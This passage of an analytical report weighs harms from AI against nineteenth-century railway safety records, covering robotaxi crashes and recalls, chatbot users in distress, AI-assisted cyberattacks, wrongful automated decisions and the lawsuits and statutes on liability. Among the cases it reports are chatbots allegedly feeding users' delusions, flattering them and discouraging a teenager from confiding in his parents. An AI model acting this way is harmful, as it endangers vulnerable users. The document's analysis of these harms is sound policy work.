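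The comparison cannot yet settle whether Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Human drivers in the Institute's data were in one fatal crash for every 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six by June 2026, too few to measure a moderate improvement. Waymo says it does not have enough miles to report deaths separately, so it combines them with serious injuries. It reports 95 per cent fewer crashes in that combined category, about three compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had.

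People outside the car, the nearest equivalent of the railways' "trespassers", seem to have been safer too. Waymo's cars were in seven crashes that injured a pedestrian and nine that injured a cyclist, where human drivers would have had 93 and 65. Teoh and colleagues found a slightly higher rate of crashes with cyclists than for human drivers, but they had only three to study, so the true rate could be well below the human one or several times higher. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025. The one most clearly the company's fault was a mechanical failure in which a wheel came off.

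### The 2026 recalls and freeway pauses

None of these rates covers freeways, where Waymo had its most conspicuous problems in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the company's account. On 11 and 19 April, six cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and sent new software to all of them between 16 and 29 June. Freeway rides resumed on 25 June.

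Waymo's cars were soon driving into closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In another incident, a car pulled onto the shoulder to overtake police who were holding back traffic. California restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November. The state called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide and recalled its whole fleet, which Rivers puts at 4,488 vehicles, but it did not yet have a lasting remedy.

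Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes. The people most at risk were road workers, who had not chosen to share their workplace with driverless cars. Their danger would not show up in a crash rate until a car hit one of them. The regulator had the incidents on file, though, and acted before anyone died. The Board of Trade could not do the same with the Great Northern Railway of Ireland before the Armagh disaster.

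A software update also reaches a fleet much faster than a new coupler could reach the railways. Waymo updated every affected car in two weeks, while American railways had seven years to comply with the Safety Appliance Act. But Waymo's update did not prevent the same kind of failure three months later. The company has had similar difficulty with school buses. NHTSA is investigating Waymo cars that passed stopped buses, and most of the violations happened after the company had issued a fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). NHTSA and federal crash investigators are also looking into a January collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Teoh and colleagues describe the child's injuries as minor.

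For other companies, the public has only case reports and crash counts. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. In 2023, a car from Cruise, then owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues identified 41 crashes of Cruise's driverless cars that a person would probably have reported to the police, but they could not calculate a crash rate without mileage data. NHTSA found that Cruise had not fully reported the dragging. McChord had made a similar complaint about railway officials, who he said held back facts that might hurt their companies.

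### Chatbot users in distress

OpenAI has published the most specific figures on users in mental distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For a chatbot with a billion weekly users, the same shares would be 1.5 million and 700,000 people a week.

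1. 0.15 per cent of a billion is 1.5 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning or intent.
2. 0.07 per cent is 700,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people may belong to both groups, so the two numbers should not be added together.
3. If the chatbot responded harmfully to one in a hundred of the 1.5 million, it would do so to 15,000 people a week.

The one-in-a-hundred figure is invented, because nobody has published the real one. OpenAI reported that an updated model behaved as its clinical advisers wanted in 91 per cent of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77 per cent for the previous model. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the test, so the 9 per cent failure rate does not apply to ordinary use.

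The shares also do not measure harm that the chatbot caused. In the American government's 2023 health survey, about one adult in twenty said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any service with a billion users will talk to many people in crisis. A chatbot might calm some of them and make others worse. To find out which happens more often, researchers would need to know what became of these users and compare them with similar people who did not use a chatbot, or used a version that responded differently. The families who have sued over suicides describe terrible individual cases, but those cases cannot show which effect is more common.

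Small detection errors also matter when the condition is rare. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 2,000, a billion users would produce 500,000 false cases a week, a third of the 1.5 million. The method could also miss people who hide their intentions. OpenAI warned that small differences in method could change its numbers considerably.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that 2.9 per cent of conversations with its chatbot Claude were about emotional support, personal advice or companionship. That figure is a share of conversations, most of them with people in no danger, whereas OpenAI's figures are shares of people. They can't be compared, just as British and German railway injury figures couldn't be.

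### Young workers in exposed jobs

AI may harm workers without any accident, because an employer uses it for work that a new recruit would have done. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for this effect in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, that covered several million workers up to July 2025. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or perform, and tracked employment by age group from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

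Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 6 per cent between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older workers in the same occupations rose. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then compared jobs within the same firm, so that a bad year for a whole company would not distort the result. They found that young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed.

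If a firm's least exposed group of young workers grew from 100 people to 110, a 13 per cent relative decline means that its most exposed group shrank from 100 to about 96. The firm may not have dismissed anyone, because hiring fewer people as others leave or age out of the group has the same effect. The person harmed may be a graduate who was never hired and does not appear in any company's records.

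The main rival explanations are that interest rates rose quickly in 2022, that technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic, and that a change in American tax law that year made software development more expensive. Comparing workers within the same firm removes the effect of shocks that hit the whole company, but not of those that hit its programmers harder than its receptionists. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same pattern after leaving out technology firms and computing jobs, which weakens these explanations. They also found that the fall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks rather than to help them do the work, which is harder to explain by interest rates.

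Two other studies from 2025 point towards smaller effects. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab found that the mix of occupations in the American workforce had not changed much faster since ChatGPT's release than in earlier periods of new technology. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours up to 2024. They found average effects close to zero and could rule out any larger than 1 per cent. Both results could be compatible with a fall among new recruits in a few occupations, since recruits are a small part of any workforce. But Danish employers may have used the tools differently, and data that end in 2024 or 2025 come from a time of much weaker systems than those now on sale.

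Like railway death rates before and after a law, the payroll figures show a change in one group but do not settle its cause.

### Labellers and moderators

Other workers are harmed while building AI systems. Companies pay people to read or watch violent and abusive material and label it so that a model can learn to recognise it. Billy Perrigo's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, in Time magazine (2023), describes how the outsourcing company Sama labelled such text for OpenAI. Workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contract paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Workers told Perrigo that they read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said it was 70. All four workers he interviewed said the work had mentally scarred them.

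Content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules, see similar material. Robert Booth reported in the Guardian in December 2024 that a psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook posts in Kenya, and that most cases were severe. This is the nearest thing to a count of moderators harmed, but it doesn't give a rate for moderators in general, because the 144 people who came forward for assessment were among 185 suing Meta, Facebook's owner, and its contractor. People who feel ill are more likely to sue, and those suing have a reason to seek a diagnosis. Even so, the large share of claimants diagnosed is a strong reason to examine moderators who have not sued.

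Nobody publishes how many people label disturbing material for AI developers, how long they do it, or how many leave because of it. Outsourcing obscures the harm much as contracting did when the railways were being built. A developer can report a safe workplace without including these workers if it buys labelling from an outsourcing firm, which may itself use smaller firms or freelancers.

### Cyberattacks and wrongful decisions

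Victims of a cyberattack usually cannot tell whether the attacker used AI, so the best evidence comes from developers who catch customers misusing their models. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services, and had threatened to publish it. That November it reported that attackers it identified as a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to target about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Neither figure includes the patients, customers or staff whose records these organisations held.

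Such counts are minimums. A developer can see only its own accounts, and an attacker who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer leaves no trace with the model's developer. Police figures are broader but do not isolate the role of AI. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 859,532 complaints for 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, but its crime categories did not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not. An increase in the total could come from better tools, more criminals or more people reporting.

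Harm from wrongful automated decisions is better documented, but only where a government or court reviewed the files. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS accuse claimants of fraud without a human check. The state later reviewed 22,427 of these decisions and found about 93 per cent of them wrong. In Australia, a scheme known as Robodebt spread a welfare recipient's yearly income evenly across the year and treated the result as evidence of overpayment. A Federal Court judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 recipients and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each.

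Both systems are useful precedents because the people they accused had no choice of supplier and the agency gained money from its mistakes. Neither used modern machine learning, and Robodebt's error was simple arithmetic, but a learned model could make the same kind of error in a way that is harder to see. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) discusses software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It used the cost of past treatment to estimate how ill a person was. Black patients had received less care for the same illnesses, so the software rated them healthier than they were. The developers had worried about bias but did not notice that their measure hid this difference in care.

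No patient could have reported that error, because patients don't know what scores equally ill people received. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues discovered it in 2019 because they had access to one hospital's records. They calculated that correcting the measure would raise the proportion of Black patients among those automatically selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

### Why incident databases cannot give a rate

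The AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor started with the non-profit Partnership on AI in 2020, collects cases across all these groups. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story. Editors decide whether it describes harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part, and whether it belongs to an existing case. The Stanford AI Index used the database to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56 per cent more than in 2023.

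That increase does not show that AI became more dangerous, or even that it did more harm. Suppose that in one year people use AI systems 100 million times, 10,000 of those uses cause harm, and newspapers report one case in a hundred. The next year use doubles, harm rises to 12,000 cases, and newspapers, now more interested in the subject, report one in fifty. Reported cases would rise from 100 to 240, although the rate of harm per use fell by 40%.

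1. The database grows from 100 incidents to 240, an increase of 140 per cent.
2. Actual harm grows by 20 per cent.
3. The rate falls from 100 harms per million uses to 60, so each use is 40 per cent less dangerous.

With different invented numbers, the database could shrink while the danger grew. Newspapers are also more likely to cover a robotaxi in a construction zone than an unfair score in a hospital's software, because the robotaxi makes a good video.

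Incident databases that copy from the press also repeat its mistakes. The case file in The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report that the November recalls covered 3,871 vehicles. That is the number in Waymo's June recall, so the journalist probably used the wrong filing. These databases are good for showing developers which failures have already happened, as McGregor intended, but they are a poor basis for judging whether AI is becoming safer.

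### What an equivalent of the 1889 statistics would contain

The ICC's first returns were useful because they combined casualties, the kind of victim and the size of the workforce, under definitions that every company had to use. Reporting on driverless cars already provides half of this. Teoh and colleagues recommend adding compulsory monthly mileage for each location, separately for cars with and without a human driver, and keeping one record per crash. Several companies can report the same crash, so the researchers had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 incidents by hand. They also want NHTSA to use the injury scale that police use and to stop companies from blacking out entire crash accounts.

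Definitions would have to stay the same, or change openly. In June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes, so counts from before and after the change aren't directly comparable. The Board of Trade's new definition of an injury caused the same problem in 1907.

Other kinds of AI would need a different measure of exposure.

| Harm | Cases to count | Exposure to divide by |
|---|---|---|
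| Chatbot users in distress | Harmful responses in a random sample that outsiders check, and what happened to the users | Active users and hours of use, by age group |
| Labellers and moderators | Diagnosed illness and departures for health reasons, including at contractors | People employed and hours spent on disturbing material |
| Automated decisions | Errors in a random sample that officials re-examine | Decisions made, by group of people affected |
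| AI-assisted attacks | Organisations and people affected, from both developers and victims | Organisations at risk, by sector |

The random samples matter because complaints miss most errors. Many people do not appeal against a wrong decision, and those who do are not typical. The data for payroll studies already exist, but private companies hold much of them and decide who may use them.

Chatbot users would be the hardest group to follow up, because researchers would have to link intimate conversations to medical or death records. Some of the people the statistics were meant to protect would reasonably object. A developer could instead give vetted researchers results for large groups, such as users of an old and a new version of the same model, without names or transcripts. Those results would not explain any single death, but they could show whether a change in the model made a difference.

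## Contracts, lawsuits and statutes: who pays for harm from AI

Better statistics would show how much harm AI causes, but who pays for it depends on contracts, insurance policies, courts and statutes, and on whether the company still has money when a case ends. In Farwell's case, Chief Justice Shaw had to infer what an engine driver and his railway had implicitly agreed about accidents. AI companies write the agreement themselves, which leaves judges less to infer.

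### What users and businesses agree to

OpenAI's terms of use cap what it owes an individual user at $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. A subscriber paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, and someone on the free version could recover at most $100. Users in the United States also agree to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator replaces the judge and jury, unless they opt out within 30 days. Anthropic's consumer terms contain a similar cap but leave disputes to the courts.

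Many courts refuse to enforce a cap on payment for death or bodily injury, and children can usually cancel a contract, but these clauses can still discourage claims. In September 2025 a Texas mother whose son had used Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, testified to a US Senate subcommittee as Jane Doe. She said the company had forced her case into arbitration because her son had accepted its terms at 15, and had argued that it owed at most $100. The company denied having offered her $100 or claimed that limit. A railwayman who drew benefits from a relief fund also gave up his right to sue, but by then he knew how badly he was hurt.

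An AI company's terms of service do not bind people who never accepted them. Suzanne Adams, aged 83, died in Connecticut in August 2025 when her son killed her and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her. Like a farmer living beside a railway, she had no contract with the company.

Business customers often take on more risk than they pass back to AI developers. OpenAI's terms require them to indemnify it, which means covering its costs if someone else sues over their use of the service. Microsoft and OpenAI both promised in 2023 to defend paying business customers against copyright claims, but those promises do not cover a claim by a patient whom a hospital's chatbot misinforms.

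The organisation that deploys the system may therefore be the only one that pays. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees.

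### Insurers and human operators

A deployer can normally pass such losses to an insurer. But Verisk, whose subsidiary drafts the standard policy wording for much of the American market, issued optional clauses for use from January 2026 that let insurers exclude injuries arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for some professional and directors' policies. Other firms sell cover for AI failures, so a large deployer can probably still buy protection. A small deployer that does not notice an exclusion in its policy may have too little money to pay its victims.

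The person nearest the machine can also get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone" because the human operator absorbs blame to protect the technology and its makers, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after iced sensors led the autopilot to disconnect. The pilots, who had flown mostly with automation, suddenly had to fly by hand, and they received much of the public criticism.

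Her account fits the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. Federal investigators found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, that Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer drove, and that the safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. A prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had been inattentive, and some of the mistakes that the Board of Trade described as "want of caution" were real too, but Uber had designed a job in which one bored person had to catch every error.

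Juries can divide the blame instead. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the fault for Naibel Benavides's death to the driver of a Tesla and 33 per cent to the company. The car was on Autopilot and the driver had been reaching for his phone when it hit her as she stood beside a parked car. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Without the punitive award, most of the money would have had to come from the driver, who was unlikely to have $86 million.

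### Proving that the AI caused the harm

Even when no contract stands in the way, a claimant must usually show that the harm would probably not have happened without the AI system. If the only evidence is statistical, the chance that the system caused a particular case is:

P = (R − 1) / R

Here R is the relative risk, the rate of harm among people who use the system divided by the rate among similar people who don't. P exceeds one half only if the system more than doubles the risk.

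1. Suppose that 1,000 of a million vulnerable people would have a serious mental health crisis in a year without a chatbot, and that 1,500 have one when they use it. R is 1.5 and P is one third.
2. The chatbot caused 500 crises, but none of the 1,500 people can show that it probably caused theirs. The company pays nothing.
3. If the chatbot caused 1,500 extra crises instead, R would be 2.5 and P would be 60 per cent. All 2,500 people could then win, including the 1,000 who would have fallen ill anyway.

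Evidence about one person can override these odds. A transcript in which a chatbot discourages someone from telling his parents is far more persuasive than an average across users. But the company holds the transcripts, and nobody has published a reliable value of R for any chatbot.

### Is a chatbot a product?

In most American states, the maker of a defective product must pay for the injuries it causes even if nobody was careless. Service providers usually pay only for negligence, and the First Amendment makes it hard to sue over words. Families suing chatbot companies therefore want courts to treat chatbots as products.

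The leading case began in 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The company argued that its characters' words were protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. She also allowed claims against Google, which had once employed the company's founders and later rehired them.

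Her distinction is easy to apply to an age check but hard to apply to flattery. A model's tendency to agree with its user is a feature that engineers can measure and reduce, but the user encounters it only as words. A higher court might have clarified this, but Character.AI agreed to settle five cases in early 2026, including Garcia's, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). The ruling therefore remains one trial judge's preliminary view, which other courts may ignore.

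The best-known family suit against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025. His parents allege defective design, failure to warn and negligence. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said that he had evaded its safeguards, and that its terms barred anyone under 18 from using the service without a parent's consent. These last two arguments resemble contributory negligence and assumption of risk, which railways used as defences in the nineteenth century. The Supreme Court decided in the case of the boy on the unlocked turntable that such defences are weaker against a child.

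Other families then sued, including a Canadian mother whose daughter died by suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. By October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of private suits, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

State governments are using a different legal theory. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, claiming that they had ignored internal and external safety warnings (Kampmark, 2026, *Defective Products*). British Columbia sued in September. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight separate suits, which share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Texas had also sued by late October (Newsroom America, 2026, *Texas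 Lawsuit Against OpenAI Could Serve as Template for AI Litigation*).

The eight states accuse OpenAI of violating consumer protection laws, as Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026) explains. They argue that it designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and then marketed it as safe while it reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. This theory largely avoids the need to prove what caused any one death, because a state only has to show that the company misled the public. The same approach produced $942 million from Meta. But penalties usually go to the state, whereas fines under the Massachusetts railway statute of 1840 went to the dead passenger's family.

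OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect. The company had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with parental controls, in August. It also said that states should make policy for the whole industry, not for one company.

### What Character.AI's bankruptcy leaves for claimants

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, which lets it keep operating while a court supervises the payment of its debts. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that attributes the bankruptcy to high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

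Character.AI's costs were probably more important than the lawsuits, and it might well have failed without being sued. According to figures from its chief executive's declaration, the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. But the lawsuits had already changed the product. After families sued, the company directed users to mental health resources and stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

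Character.AI, worth $1 billion in 2023, now has little to divide. CNN puts its assets at $50 million to $100 million, and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's own account, names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform. The bid was worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology and for some of the company's legal claims. The judge is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

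Character.ai wants to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes a contract that Smirks and Pangs signed before the auction. It required the court to find that the buyer had no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale closed. If the judge approves similar terms, the new owner will get the characters and adult users' chat histories, while the families' claims will stay with the old company.

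Those families could still look for money in several places.

- **The sale proceeds.** Injured people without security for their claims rank behind secured lenders, the lawyers and bankers running the bankruptcy, and some other debts. They then share what remains with ordinary creditors such as suppliers.
- **The company's insurance.** Policies that cover the claims could pay even though the company cannot.
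- **Other defendants.** Google was a defendant in Garcia's case, and the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, alongside the company. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled, in the bankruptcy of the drug maker Purdue Pharma, that a reorganisation plan cannot release such outsiders from liability without the claimants' consent.

The two sales bring in at most $44.7 million in cash. Suppose lawyers, bankers and creditors with priority take $14.7 million, and the families and other ordinary creditors have valid claims totaling $100 million. Each would receive 30 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $5 million claim would get $1.5 million. The real claims and costs could be much higher or lower. Families who settled in January and received their money have probably kept all of it, while anyone still waiting for a payment must wait with the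 other creditors.

State governments can keep suing a bankrupt company to enforce safety laws, but they generally can't collect money from it ahead of other creditors. Their influence here comes mostly from objecting to the sale. Forty-two attorneys general tried to block it over children's privacy (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). They said the company held the chats of more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. The company says it will not transfer the accounts and data of under-18s to the buyer.

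### The statutes in December 2026

Legislators have written more rules for preventing harm from AI than for paying its victims.

| Law | Status | Can an injured person claim money under it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive, 2024 | National laws due by 9 December 2026 | Yes, without proving fault |
| EU AI Liability Directive, proposed 2022 | The European Commission withdrew it in 2025 | No |
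| EU AI Act, 2024 | Partly in force, with high-risk duties delayed to 2027 and 2028 | No |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53), 2025 | In force since January 2026 | No |
| California's companion chatbot law (SB 243), 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Yes, at least $1,000 per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Takes effect in January 2027 | No |

The revised Product Liability Directive is the most important for victims. The EU's 1985 directive made manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, but left unclear whether it covered software. The new one expressly includes software and AI systems, and it covers medically recognised psychological harm. Companies cannot use their terms of service to avoid liability, and courts can order them to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, but the claimant shows that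 it is likely, the court must presume it unless the company proves otherwise.

The directive applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so older systems generally stay under the old rules. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, which excludes most people whom an automated system wrongly accuses or rejects. Member states may let a company escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect when it released the product. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have helped in some of the cases that this directive excludes, by making it easier to prove cause in claims based on fault.

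The AI Act imposes duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight on "high-risk" uses, which include hiring and decisions about public benefits. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The EU postponed them to December 2027 for most such uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, largely because the technical standards were not ready.

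California's frontier AI law applies to developers of the models trained with the most computing power. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and all of them must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York will require reports within 72 hours. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's can seek up to $3 million for repeat violations. Since January, another California law, AB 316, has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, an argument much like the one Air Canada tried.

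The reporting duties focus on disasters. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage, so a single suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would rarely qualify as an incident. The Board of Trade's early railway returns were similarly biased towards accidents that endangered the public. The EU has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025, but its reporting rules for hiring and benefits software apply only once the delayed high-risk category takes effect.

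### Bills that would extend or limit liability

Some bills in Congress would increase AI developers' liability, and others would reduce it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the question in Garcia's case by classifying AI systems as products. Injured people could sue developers in federal court over defective design or inadequate warnings, and developers could not use their terms of service to take that right away.

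Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from liability when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their systems. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical information about the model and its instructions. It would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or committed deliberate misconduct. A patient harmed by a protected developer's AI diagnosis would have to sue the doctor instead. Lummis argues that professionals must judge for themselves which tools to trust. This is reasonable if the published information lets a doctor recognise the errors, but even the developers of the hospital software that underestimated Black patients' needs did not notice the problem.

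An Illinois bill from 2026, SB 3444, would go further and excuse frontier developers from liability for very large disasters if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill. It would protect developers in the disasters where they would be least able to compensate the victims.

### How long the rules have taken

Some AI hazards already have a measurable regulatory lag.

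| Remedy | Workable by | Compulsory from | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting crashes of automated cars | 2014, under California's testing rules | 2021, nationally | About 7 years |
| Publishing plans for catastrophic risks | September 2023, at Anthropic | January 2026, in California | 2 years 3 months |
| Directing distressed chatbot users to help | October 2024, at Character.AI | January 2026, in California | 1 year 3 months |

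The two shorter lags compare well with the 13 years that American trainmen waited between the first common coupler standard and the final deadline. But the remedies in those two cases were cheap, and companies had already adopted them voluntarily. The lag also depends on the starting point. Google began showing a suicide helpline above the results of related searches in 2010, and if the remedy became workable then, the lag for chatbots is about 16 years. Other hazards, such as flattery that feeds a delusion, have no agreed remedy, so their lag has not started.

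Compensating victims has taken longer. EU countries are extending strict product liability to software 41 years after the first directive. In the United States, whether a chatbot counts as a product still depends on the state and the judge.

### Negligence, strict liability or a cap

Supporters of negligence argue that it rewards careful companies. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, add that American courts ask what was reasonable, not only what was customary. In 1932 a court held a tugboat owner liable for not carrying a working radio, although most tugs had none, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. By that reasoning, a developer that ignored a cheap safeguard could not defend itself by saying its rivals ignored it too. Kierans and colleagues think voluntary standards, such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, could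 help courts decide what is reasonable.

Under negligence law, a careful company can hurt people without having to compensate them. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because Walters had not shown that the company took less care than a reasonable developer would. He suffered little, since the journalist did not believe the story. But in a more serious case the same reasoning would leave the victim with the loss, as it left farmers with the cost of fires that careful train crews could not prevent. Negligence also requires evidence of what the company knew and did. Kierans and colleagues therefore want developers to document their safety work, which would help careful companies defend themselves and help victims identify careless ones.

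Under strict liability the victim needs less of that evidence. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) draws on research showing that developers can usually prevent harm more cheaply than users, especially as systems become more autonomous. The railway evidence gives this some support, because large American companies built safety departments after the 1908 law made a worker's death cost them more.

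One reply is that developers do not control everything. Compensation seems to have increased deaths among coal miners, who decided when to prop up the roof. A deployer that ignores a model's warnings has similar control. A company that must pay for every bad conversation may also stop its chatbot from talking to distressed people, including those it would have helped. Strict product liability partly addresses this problem by requiring a defect, as the EU directive does. Courts will then have to decide how often a chatbot may respond badly before it counts as defective.

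Trout proposes strict but capped liability for catastrophes. The developer alone would be liable, whether or not it was careless, up to a fixed limit, and would have to carry insurance. The model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the American nuclear industry's liability. A cap favours the developer less than it seems to, because bankruptcy already limits what the developer can pay. Suppose that a developer with $10 billion in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and that a precaution costing $15 million a year would halve the risk. The precaution would reduce expected harm by $50 million a year, but it would reduce the developer's own expected loss by only $5 million, because the developer can't lose more than its assets.

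1. The expected harm is $100 million a year, so the precaution prevents $50 million of it and is well worth buying.
2. Without insurance, the developer can lose only its $10 billion. Its expected loss is $10 million a year, and the precaution saves it $5 million. It does not buy it.
3. With a cap of $50 billion and compulsory insurance, a fair premium is $50 million a year. The precaution halves the premium and saves $25 million, so the developer buys it.

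This works only if the insurer can estimate the risk and adjusts the premium. Trout expects insurers to pool their money, inspect developers and push them to improve their practices, as nuclear insurers do. He also thinks compulsory premiums would restrain overconfident companies, which might otherwise win the market because they underestimate the danger. Insurers' recent exclusions suggest many do not yet want this role, but a legal cap would make the risk easier to insure.

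Kierans and colleagues point out that a cap on liability does not limit the harm itself, so victims or taxpayers in the example would still bear up to $50 billion. Making the developer solely liable also gives deployers less reason to be careful, since a power company that recklessly connected a model to its controls would owe the victims nothing. Trout's cap would apply only to catastrophes, so the families suing OpenAI and Character.AI would still depend on ordinary product liability and negligence law.

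## Reasoning by analogy: which features of the railway history carry over to AI

Trout modelled his capped liability on the nuclear industry, and Huang based his optimism on the car. Using the railways to predict AI's effects is also reasoning by analogy, so it needs the same scrutiny.

The railway record can disprove general claims about technology. American railway work grew more dangerous after the mid-1950s, which is enough to refute the claim that experience alone makes a technology safe. The record also shows why some changes happened. For example, large companies set up safety departments once a worker's death cost them much more. But we can't use it to estimate probabilities, because it covers one technology in two countries. Those countries aren't independent cases either, since they shared a legal tradition and British engineers tested American brakes.

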